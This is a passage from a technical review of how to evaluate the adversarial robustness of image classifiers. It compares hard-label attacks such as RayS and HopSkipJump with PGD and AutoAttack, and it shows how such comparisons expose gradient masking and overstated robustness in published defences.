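The paper also gives no HopSkipJump success rate for the undefended detector, so it is unclear how much of the 81.3% failure rate was due to the defence. In Chen and Gu's tests on two undefended ImageNet networks, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 19.9% and 23.7% of images with 10,000 queries. Those tests used different networks and data, and the first figure is doubtful for the reasons above, but they show that the success rate can be low even without a defence. The detector paper's summary row also reports an average of 1,603 "queries" across three attacks. One of these is a white-box attack that averaged 38 steps, so the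 figure mixes gradient computations with label and score queries.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) did include an undefended control in *A Few Large Shifts*. They propose a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and they count an attack as successful only if it changes the label and escapes detection. To check for masking, they ran SimBA, a score-based attack, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Without the detector, the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 5.54%, so 1,000 queries were enough to fool it. With the detector set to reject 5% of harmless images, robust accuracy was 97.62%.

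The control showed only that SimBA could fool the classifier. SimBA used the classifier's output and was not optimized to evade the detector. When Yun and colleagues ran a white-box attack on the classifier and detector together, robust accuracy at the same setting was between 20.72% and 23.39%. The gradient-free check had overestimated robust accuracy by about 75 percentage points. Yun and colleagues report both results and list stronger query attacks as future work. A hard-label attack could target the whole system by treating a rejected input as a failed attempt, though it would probably need many more than 1,000 queries.

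### Choosing and reporting a budget

The most informative way to report a budget is to plot R(q) for the whole run, with q on a logarithmic scale and measured by a counter that records every call to the model. The plot requires no extra queries because the attack has already computed every point. Readers can use it to compare attacks at any budget and see whether the curve was still falling when the run ended.

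A simple test for convergence is to double the budget and record how far robust accuracy drops, but this can mislead if the initial budget is too small. Boundary Attack's median distance on the undefended CIFAR-10 network fell by only 17% when the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 5,000, then by 82% when it rose to 20,000. A tester who doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 would probably have seen almost no change and stopped, with most images still counted as robust.

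Testers can catch this mistake with an undefended control, which is the same architecture trained on the same data without the defence and attacked with the same code and perturbation limit. If the control's robust accuracy is still well above zero, the attack is too weak or too short, and its result on the defended network means little. Reaching zero on the control is necessary but not sufficient. RayS needed a median of 344 queries per success on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, but its curves on defended networks took thousands of iterations to level off. The doubling test should therefore start from a budget that reaches zero on the control, and continue on the defended network until another doubling makes little difference to robust accuracy or ADBD.

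A large query budget can require a lot of computation. Running RayS with 40,000 queries on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 400 million forward passes, while 100 steps of PGD take one million forward and one million backward passes. An outside attacker may have to use fewer queries because of rate limits. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute, so 25,000 queries on a single image would take about 14 minutes. Testers with their own copy of the model don't have this limit, and can save computation by attacking fewer images. Chen and Gu recommend about 1,000 for a quick check. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points in either direction. Using fewer queries per image instead can only raise the measured robust accuracy, and a tester cannot tell by how much without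 running the longer attack.

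## What should a comparison with PGD and AutoAttack show?

Running PGD and a hard-label attack until their results level off gives a tester two measured robust accuracies for the same model. The conclusions the tester can draw depend on which images each attack succeeded on.

A white-box attacker can also query labels, so the best possible white-box attack breaks every image that any hard-label attack breaks under the same perturbation limit. PGD is only one white-box attack and may not be the best. If a hard-label attack breaks an image that PGD missed under the same limit, PGD was not optimal on that image.

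Let R_P and R_H be the robust accuracies measured with PGD and with the hard-label attack, R_PH the share of test images that survive both, and R* the true robust accuracy. Then

$$R^{*}\;\le\;R_{PH}\;\le\;\min(R_P,\,R_H).$$

Each image that only the hard-label attack breaks lowers R_PH below R_P, which proves that PGD overestimated the model's robustness. If PGD breaks more images, that doesn't prove its estimate is accurate, because a hard-label attack works with much less information and should usually do worse, whether or not the model masks its gradients. Both attacks may also miss the same adversarial examples.

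The comparison proves that PGD failed, but it does not show why. The gradients may have been misleading, or PGD may have taken too few steps, used an unsuitable step size or contained a programming error. A few misses are normal even on a sound defence. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, an improved version of PGD left a robust accuracy of 44.75%, and AutoAttack left 44.04%. The PGD variant therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 71 of the 10,000 test images, although Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in this defence.

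### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which has probably become stuck at a poor local optimum.
- A black-box attack, which does not use the model's gradients, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images, although unlimited changes could turn any picture into a picture of something else.
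- Random sampling inside the box, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger perturbation limit does not raise the attack success rate much.

When a hard-label attack beats PGD, a black-box attack has beaten a white-box one. Random sampling is also a hard-label attack, since it checks only the labels of the points it draws. It is very weak, because 100,000 random points cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional box. RayS and HopSkipJump use each label to choose the next query, so they can expose masking that random sampling would miss.

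The signs that involve larger perturbations are easy to check because they only require running PGD at several values of ε. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not cover every case of masking.

Other guidance on testing defences gives similar advice. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* warns against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone, because a network can learn to make its gradient point the wrong way near each image without changing anything further from the image. The 2019 guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini and colleagues, strongly recommend adding gradient-free attacks, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026). Yadav and colleagues followed that advice, and their results are described below.

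### What AutoAttack adds to PGD

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein designed it to need no tuning because they had found that PGD's fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss could each make it fail. When they ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, the loss tended to level off too low at every size.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks use Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole box, and checks its progress at fixed points, which fall at about steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a run of 100. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size was not halved at that last checkpoint.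 After each halving, it restarts from the best point found. The user chooses only the number of steps. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models.

One APGD attack maximises the cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, whose basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{true}}}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

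where z_wrong is the largest logit of any wrong class, z_true is the logit of the true class, and z_1st and z_3rd are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. On the toy classifier, the DLR is −0.5 at the original input, and its gradient is (1.875, 2.5), with or without the scaling. APGD's first step from there raises both values to the limit of 0.1, where the label changes to B. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

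The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than any adversarial example inside the box. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and a target class with a flat surface, and it also tries nine targets.

The fourth is Square Attack, a random search that uses scores but no gradients. As Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues describe in *Square Attack*, it changes square patches at random positions while keeping the perturbation close to the edge of the box. It keeps each change that improves its loss. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

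These attacks fail on different models. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best one on the same model. The largest shortfall was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB, but less than 12 for APGD with the DLR loss. A fixed set of attacks still cannot suit every defence. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a randomised ensemble of networks had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an attack adapted to the ensemble. AutoAttack's developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

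### When Square beats the gradient-based attacks

If Square breaks images that the three white-box attacks miss, then by the same inclusion argument the white-box attacks were not optimal. Croce and Hein's results for individual attacks show how often this happens and how much it matters.

Among 28 CIFAR-10 models tested under an l-infinity limit, Square beat all three white-box attacks on only one, a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Robust accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under APGD with DLR, and 20.44% under Square, while FAB broke no images. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, so the gradient-based attacks broke some images that Square missed.

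Comparing Square with only the cross-entropy version of APGD is a more sensitive test, and it is closer to what a tester who has run only PGD would do. Square beat APGD on seven of the 28 models. For six of these, the published robust accuracy was more than ten points higher than AutoAttack's result. The seventh was the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, whose designers had not been misled. Four other models also had published figures more than ten points too high, but Square did worse than APGD on all of them. A better result from Square was therefore a good reason to distrust the published figure, which could still be wrong when Square did worse.

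A defence can still be robust when Square beats the white-box attacks on it, as results on MNIST show. With ε = 0.3, Square beat every white-box attack on eight of nine models and tied for best on the ninth. One of those eight had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. APGD with cross-entropy reduced this model's accuracy to 95.32%, and Square reduced it to 93.97%. The APGD result therefore overestimated the model's robustness by at least 1.35 percentage points, but nearly all of the robustness it measured was real.

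### What a hard-label attack adds to Square

Square can make progress only if the scores change before the label does. When the probabilities are rounded to 1 and 0, as on the toy classifier with scaled logits, Square can only guess. Guessing would work on the toy classifier, because one of the four corners of the box is adversarial, but it would fail for most images with 3,072 values.

A white-box tester can often avoid this problem by giving Square the logits instead of the rounded probabilities. A hard-label attack is still useful when the logits are flat or misleading, or when the tester is examining someone else's system and receives only labels. RayS and HopSkipJump also estimate each image's distance to the decision boundary, so the tester can see whether the surviving images' estimated distances are just above the perturbation limit or far above it.

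Running both Square, which uses the model's scores, and a hard-label attack helps to locate a fault. If both break images that the gradient-based attacks missed, the scores are probably informative and the gradients are not. If only the hard-label attack breaks them, the scores may be uninformative too. If only Square breaks them, the hard-label attack has probably run out of queries or stopped at a poor local optimum. Square normally has the advantage on a model with useful scores, since each score contains more information than a label.

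### Making the results comparable

The hard-label attack and the attack it is compared with must run on the same images, which should all be images that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Both attacks must also call the same function, and that function must include any resizing, normalisation or cleaning of the image. Suppose a model's preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, and PGD runs on the preprocessed values while the hard-label attack runs on the original ones. A limit of 0.031 would then allow PGD to change the original pixels by less than 0.008. The hard-label attack would easily outperform PGD because it could make larger changes, so the result would not be evidence about the gradients.

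Small differences in ε also matter. Some papers use ε = 8/255 and others use 0.031, which is about 1% smaller, so an adversarial example with a largest change of 0.0312 would count under the first limit but not the second. A separate script should therefore recompute the label and largest change of every adversarial example from both attacks, and confirm that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

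Each attack, including PGD, should run until a larger budget makes little difference, as in the doubling test described earlier. If the hard-label attack beats a ten-step PGD run, the reason may be only that ten steps were too few.

Finally, the tester should compare the results image by image. Two robust accuracies can hide a disagreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly and the two attacks give these results:

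| | Hard-label attack succeeds | Hard-label attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD succeeds | 310 | 90 | 400 |
| PGD fails | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Total | 340 | 510 | 850 |

Robust accuracy is 45.0% under PGD and 51.0% under the hard-label attack. But the hard-label attack broke 30 images that PGD had missed, so the model's robust accuracy on this sample is at most 42.0%. A tester who compared only the first two figures would conclude that PGD was the stronger attack and that nothing was wrong.

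No statistical test is needed to confirm those 30 failures, since anyone can check the adversarial example for each. Sampling error matters only when generalizing beyond the sample. The share of all test images that only the hard-label attack would break is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 4%. The combined robust accuracy of 42.0% has a margin of error of about three points.

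Using the same images for both attacks also makes the comparison more precise. The six-point difference between the attacks has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. It would have been 4.4 points if each attack had run on its own random sample of 1,000 images.

The hard-label attack failed on 90 of the images that PGD broke, or 22.5%, so its failure on the remaining 420 is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if it had found nothing that PGD missed, the tester could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that this particular attack would succeed where PGD fails on fewer than about 0.3% of images. A different attack might do so on many more.

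### Finding the cause

For each of the 30 images, the tester can compare PGD's surrogate loss at the adversarial example with the loss at the point where PGD stopped. If the loss is higher at the adversarial example, PGD failed to maximise its own objective, which suggests a problem with the gradients, the step size or the number of steps. On the toy classifier with scaled logits, PGD stops at the original input, where the loss is 0, although the loss at u = v = 0.1 is 500. If the loss is lower at the adversarial example, PGD found a point with a higher loss, but maximising that loss led it away from a misclassified point. This can happen with cross-entropy when there are three or more classes.

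The next step is to repair the gradient attack and run it again on the same 30 images. Athalye and colleagues developed repairs for the three kinds of gradient obfuscation, and APGD and the DLR loss address two more general problems:

| Suspected cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Unsuitable step size or too few steps | APGD, with more steps and restarts |
| Very large logits | The DLR loss, or division of the logits by a constant |
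| A step without a useful derivative | Run the real step forwards, but use the derivative of a smooth substitute |
| Random changes to the input or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| An optimisation loop before the classifier | Search only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged |

The repair for a missing derivative is called backward pass differentiable approximation. For a cleaning step g that changes the image only slightly, the simplest substitute is the identity function, so the attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image g(x) and applies it to x. The repair for randomness, expectation over transformation, uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

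$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[f(t(x))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\bigl[\nabla_x f(t(x))\bigr].$$

Here t is a random transformation of the input, and f is the classifier. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested randomised defences.

If ten more restarts of ordinary PGD break 25 of the 30 images, the original run was too short or unlucky. If the restarts break only two but APGD with the DLR loss breaks 29, the cross-entropy gradient was the problem. The network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has very large logits, followed the second pattern. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, 47.99% under Square and 44.50% under APGD with the DLR loss.

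*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) aims to make this work easier for people with little experience of attacking models. It sorts known failures into four types by where they arise in the attack's optimisation, and proposes automatic tests to detect them and ways to fix them. If no fix recovers the 30 images, the cause remains unknown, but the lower combined robust accuracy is still valid.

### A case where Square came last

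Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, checked a defence called A3 for several of the warning signs. A3 is a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with the module, robust accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as ε increased, and Square was the weakest of AutoAttack's four attacks. One would expect these results from a model with useful gradients, and Gonçalves and colleagues took them as evidence that A3 does not rely on gradient obfuscation.

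Their main results show that PGD nevertheless overestimated the benefit of the module:

| Robust accuracy (%) | Without A3 | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51 | 57.01 | 9.50 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.19 | 52.33 | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28 | 47.28 | 3.00 |

The gain under AutoAttack was three points, less than a third of the gain under PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the difference between logits, did slightly worse than PGD on the network without the module and clearly better on the network with it. The module therefore seems to have made the cross-entropy loss less useful for finding adversarial examples. Comparing Square with AutoAttack's white-box attacks could not reveal this, because those attacks had already found the adversarial examples that PGD missed. The three-point gain under AutoAttack may well be real.

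### A case where a gradient-free attack beat PGD

Yadav and colleagues tested kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples. They also tested random-feature classifiers, which approximate kernel machines by adding up many waves with randomly chosen frequencies. To check for masking, they used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA. This attack estimates a gradient by changing all the input values at once, each up or down at random, and comparing the losses on either side:

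$$\hat g(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L(x+\alpha\Delta^{(j)},y)-L(x-\alpha\Delta^{(j)},y)}{2\alpha}\,\Delta^{(j)} .$$

Each Δ is a random list of plus and minus ones, and α is the size of the test change. Yadav and colleagues used 16 random lists per estimate for most models, which takes 32 evaluations of the loss. SPSA is a score-based attack because it needs the loss, but the same reasoning applies when it outperforms PGD as when a hard-label attack does.

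The results differed sharply between random-feature classifiers that approximated the Laplacian kernel to classify handwritten Japanese characters and those that approximated the Gaussian kernel to classify pictures of clothing.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Laplacian, PGD | Laplacian, SPSA | Gaussian, PGD | Gaussian, SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | 89.43 | 89.43 | 89.66 | 89.66 |
| ε = 1/255 | 87.22 | 77.11 | 84.63 | 85.69 |
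| ε = 8/255 | 84.62 | 30.12 | 42.91 | 49.19 |
| ε = 20/255 | 81.08 | 8.55 | 6.85 | 15.96 |
| ε = 55/255 | 59.37 | 8.04 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At ε = 8/255, the Laplacian classifier's robust accuracy was 54.5 points lower under SPSA than under PGD. We can therefore infer, without an image-by-image comparison, that at least 54.5% of the test images were broken by SPSA but not by PGD. PGD's results were also suspicious, since 59.37% of the images were still classified correctly when it could change every pixel by more than a fifth of its range.

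Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the frequencies of the waves. The Laplacian kernel requires frequencies drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. In 50,000 draws, the largest is typically tens of thousands of times the median size, compared with about six times for a Gaussian distribution. A calculation for a single wave, cos(w·x), suggests why this hurts PGD more than SPSA. Along a direction Δ, the exact slope and SPSA's estimate of it are

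$$-\sin(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\Delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\sin(w\cdot x)\,\frac{\sin(\alpha\,w\cdot\Delta)}{\alpha}.$$

A wave's exact slope grows without limit as its frequency w increases, so a few very fast waves can dominate the gradient, even though each reverses direction after a tiny change to the input. SPSA's estimate of a wave's slope can never exceed 1/α times the wave's height. At ε = 8/255, α was 0.001, so the limit was 1,000 times the height. SPSA could therefore follow the slower waves, which matter more over the distances the attack must cover.

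PGD was stronger than SPSA on the other kinds of model, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models did not mask their gradients. SPSA was too weak to justify that conclusion. Against a Laplacian support vector machine on the Japanese characters, with ε = 40/255, PGD left a robust accuracy of 11.37% and SPSA left 69.24%. For at least 57.87% of the test images, PGD found an adversarial example and SPSA did not, so SPSA could easily have missed others that PGD also missed.

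Yadav and colleagues use the name AutoAttack for APGD with cross-entropy alone, without the DLR loss, FAB or Square. Their fixed-step PGD also used cross-entropy, so a fault in that loss could have affected both white-box attacks. Running APGD with the DLR loss on the images that only SPSA broke would help distinguish a problem with the loss from the problem with fast waves.

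## Which defences have hard-label attacks shown to be weaker than they looked?

Hard-label attacks have shown that defensive distillation and three variants of adversarial training were much less robust than common gradient-based attacks had suggested. They did not show this for standard adversarial training. Gradient-based attacks with better settings also revealed the weaknesses in distillation and the three variants, and showed that the variants were even weaker than the hard-label attacks had indicated. Comparing the results therefore shows how much of an overestimate a hard-label attack can detect.

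### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation makes a network's logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's code to train distilled networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They attacked both networks with FGSM, which needs that gradient, and with Boundary Attack. The table shows the median l2 distances, converted from the squared distances per input value in the paper:

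| Median l2 distance | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 5.74 | attack failed |
| MNIST, Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.28 | attack failed |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Distillation stopped FGSM completely but increased the distance that Boundary Attack found by only 8% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the increase was 52%, which is more than the paper's phrase "fairly similar" suggests. But the CIFAR-10 distance was still only 0.20. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that changes each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

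Chen and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST with HopSkipJump, under an l-infinity limit of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Chen and Gu ran HopSkipJump on an undefended MNIST network with the same limit and up to 10,000 queries, and it succeeded on 91.2% of images. The two networks had different architectures, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but distillation seems to have given almost no protection.

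Carlini and Wagner had to work out why the gradients vanished before they could break defensive distillation. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump exposed the defence's weakness without being adapted to it.

### Other defences on MNIST

Chen and colleagues also tested region-based classification, which adds randomness to hide the gradients. It draws random points from a small cube around the image, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. With a perturbation limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as white-box attacks adapted with backward pass differentiable approximation. Chen and colleagues had to make HopSkipJump's binary search less precise because the random votes blurred the decision boundary.

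The third defence in their tests was a public MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images, while the basic iterative method (BIM), an early form of PGD, succeeded on 7.4%. HopSkipJump must therefore have succeeded where BIM failed on at least 3.6% of the images. By the reasoning in the previous section, this proves that BIM was not the best possible attack on this network.

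The defence was still robust. HopSkipJump left an accuracy of 87.58%, and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack run on an MNIST network from the same group left 88.50%. If the two networks were the same, HopSkipJump was about as strong as AutoAttack here. BIM overestimated the robustness by only a few points, whereas the gradient-based result on the distilled network was almost entirely wrong. A hard-label attack can beat a gradient-based one in both situations, so the size of the difference matters.

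HopSkipJump can also attack a model that has no gradients. Chen and colleagues built one that turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They used only the l2 version of the attack. When the threshold between black and white was 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an l2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. A threshold of 0.5 made the model harder to attack. HopSkipJump then needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, while Boundary Attack's median distance was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

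An l-infinity test would have made the second model look much more robust. More than 91% of MNIST pixels are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so they must change by at least 0.4 to cross a threshold of 0.5. An attack with a perturbation limit of 0.3 cannot move these pixels across it. The model's resistance to small l-infinity changes is therefore partly real, even though a few larger changes fool it easily.

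### RayS on five CIFAR-10 defences

Chen and Gu used RayS to check five defences, all with the WideResNet architecture:

- Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, trains the network on adversarial examples.
- TRADES modifies adversarial training to balance robustness against accuracy on unaltered images.
- Sensible Adversarial Training stops altering a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it.
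- Feature Scattering creates its adversarial training images without using their labels.
- Adversarial Interpolation alters the labels of the training images as well as the images themselves.

The last three defences were new at the time, and their papers claimed state-of-the-art robustness. Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 random test images with a perturbation limit of 0.031 and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image. In the table, PGD-100 is PGD with the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and a step size of 0.007. CW-100 is the same attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. The last column gives the average decision boundary distance (ADBD) that RayS measured.

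| Robust accuracy (%) | No attack | PGD-100 | CW-100 | Square | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 52.7 | 76.8 | 54.0 | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 71.6 | 57.3 | 0.040 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 58.2 | 66.6 | 42.5 | 0.029 |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 0.030 |
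| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 46.9 | 0.031 |

RayS was slightly weaker than PGD against adversarial training and TRADES, as expected of an attack that uses only labels. Against the three newer defences, robust accuracy was far lower under RayS than under PGD, by 17.6 percentage points for Sensible Adversarial Training, 25.9 for Feature Scattering and 28.4 for Adversarial Interpolation. Each difference is a lower limit on the share of test images that RayS broke and PGD did not.

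All three newer defences looked more robust than TRADES and adversarial training under PGD, but were less robust under RayS. Adversarial Interpolation's 75.3% under PGD is higher than the current top "best known" robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. That figure is 73.71%, achieved by a much larger network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

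Running PGD longer would not have solved the problem. When Chen and Gu increased the number of steps from 20 to 100, robust accuracy fell by 2.0 points for Sensible Adversarial Training, 2.4 for Feature Scattering and 0.3 for Adversarial Interpolation. A tester who checked for convergence by adding steps would have concluded that PGD had nearly converged.

### What the weaker hard-label attacks found

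HopSkipJump would have revealed these weaknesses much less clearly. It beat PGD by 4.8 points on Adversarial Interpolation and by 0.4 points, or four images, on Feature Scattering, but was 6.5 points worse than PGD on Sensible Adversarial Training. Chen and colleagues had concluded from their MNIST tests that masked gradients were not a barrier to HopSkipJump. That seems too optimistic for CIFAR-10 under a small l-infinity limit, where the attack failed to reveal most of the defences' weakness. Sign-OPT revealed none of it, leaving a robust accuracy of at least 84% on all five defences.

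The average decision boundary distance (ADBD) is more informative, even for these weak attacks. HopSkipJump's ADBD was 0.060 for adversarial training and 0.064 for TRADES, but 0.044 to 0.049 for the newer defences. Sign-OPT's was about 0.20 for the first two and 0.169 to 0.175 for the others. Both attacks greatly overestimated the distances but, like RayS, measured shorter ones for the newer defences.

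Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain this pattern. Adversarial training and TRADES had higher averages than the newer defences even though they misclassified more unaltered images, which should have lowered their averages. Leaving out the misclassified images raises RayS's average to about 0.043 for adversarial training and 0.047 for TRADES, compared with 0.032 to 0.034 for the newer defences.

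When a hard-label attack is too weak to find many adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, it could therefore still be useful to compare the boundary distances it finds with those for a well-tested defence. If a new defence looks much more robust than adversarial training when attacked with PGD, but the same hard-label attack on both finds closer boundaries for the new defence, the PGD result is suspect. The evidence for this comes from only five networks, all with similar architectures.

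### AutoAttack found a larger problem

Croce and Hein tested the same three newer defences with AutoAttack, also in 2020. It left a robust accuracy of 34.22% for Sensible Adversarial Training, 36.64% for Feature Scattering and 36.45% for Adversarial Interpolation. All three figures are well below the accuracies RayS left, and below the 44.04% that AutoAttack left for the original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

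RayS had therefore detected the problem but understated its size. Adversarial Interpolation had reported a robust accuracy of 68.7%. RayS lowered that figure by about 22 points, and AutoAttack lowered it by 32. For Feature Scattering, RayS lowered the reported accuracy by 16 points and AutoAttack by 24.

The RayS paper has no AutoAttack results, but Chen and Gu maintain a ranking of 16 defences in their code repository, and 11 of these also appear in Croce and Hein's tables. The next table combines the two sources. Its first eight rows are standard adversarial training and variants of it that have held up fairly well.

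| Robust accuracy (%) | Published | RayS | AutoAttack | Published minus AutoAttack | RayS minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++ | 56.3 | 62.1 | 56.0 | 0.3 | 6.1 |
| Pretraining | 57.4 | 60.1 | 54.9 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Fast adversarial training | 46.1 | 50.1 | 43.2 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| RST | 62.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial training (original) | 47.0 | 50.7 | 44.0 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
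| TRADES | 56.4 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Robust-overfitting | 58.0 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| MMA | 47.2 | 47.7 | 41.4 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 57.2 | 43.9 | 34.2 | 23.0 | 9.7 |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7 | 46.9 | 36.5 | 32.2 | 10.4 |

AutoAttack gave a lower figure than RayS for every defence. The last two columns show how large an overestimate must be before RayS reveals it. Let P be the published robust accuracy, H the result of the hard-label attack and A the result of AutoAttack. Then

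$$P-H=(P-A)-(H-A).$$

RayS can detect that a published robust accuracy is too high only if the overestimate, measured against AutoAttack, is larger than RayS's own. For the first eight defences, RayS's figures were 4.2 to 6.9 points above AutoAttack's, so it would usually miss an overestimate of less than about five points. It missed overestimates of 4.6 points for Robust-overfitting and 5.8 points for MMA. The overestimates for the three newer defences were several times larger, and RayS detected them easily.

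The repository also lists a defence called MART, which does not appear in Croce and Hein's tables. Its robust accuracy was 62.2% under RayS, compared with the published 65.0%. MART was the only other defence in the ranking for which RayS gave a lower figure than the published one. If the RayS figure was again four to seven points above AutoAttack's, AutoAttack would give about 55% to 58%, and the published figure would be roughly 7 to 10 points too high.

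Chen and Gu warn in the repository that RayS may report higher robust accuracy than white-box attacks for truly robust models, and they refer readers to AutoAttack for the best estimate. AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the MeanSparse defence at 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks that approximate the derivative of its added operation lowered this to 73.10%.

### Differences in images and networks

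The figures for RayS and AutoAttack come from separate experiments, so some of the gap between them may have other causes. Croce and Hein used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The repository gives the same number for its RayS results, but this is doubtful for TRADES, Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation. Its figures for these three defences match those in the RayS paper to the last digit, and the paper used only 1,000 images. Separate tests on 1,000 and 10,000 images would be very unlikely to give identical figures for all three.

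The accuracies on unaltered images point the same way. For six of the defences in the table, the repository's figure agrees with Croce and Hein's apart from rounding. For TRADES and the three newer defences, it is between 0.4 and 1.3 points higher and identical to the figure in the RayS paper. The likeliest explanation is that these results come from the original 1,000 images, which happened to be slightly easier than average. (Another possibility is that the two groups used different copies of the trained networks, which is probably what happened with fast adversarial training.)

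The RayS figures for the newer defences therefore have a margin of error of about three points and may be roughly a point too high because of the images. The result for Sensible Adversarial Training is 42.5% in the paper and 43.9% in the repository, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. Croce and Hein also used a slightly larger perturbation limit, 8/255, for these defences. These differences are too small to explain gaps of 8 to 10 points or to cast doubt on RayS's much larger advantage over PGD.

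### Did the surrogate losses mislead PGD?

Chen and Gu suggest that PGD failed on the newer defences because its surrogate loss is a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.40 at two points. At the first, one wrong class has 0.39, while at the second, the nine wrong classes have about 0.07 each. The cross-entropy is 0.92 at both points, although the first is nearly misclassified and the second probably isn't. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always better for the attacker.

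The results give this explanation some support. Chen and Gu also ran SignHunter, a score-based attack that uses the cross-entropy but not its gradient. Square uses scores too, but with the same loss as CW-100. Attacks with the same loss gave similar results, whether or not they used gradients:

| Robust accuracy (%) | PGD-100 (cross-entropy) | SignHunter (cross-entropy) | CW-100 (logit difference) | Square (logit difference) |
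|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1 | 61.9 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
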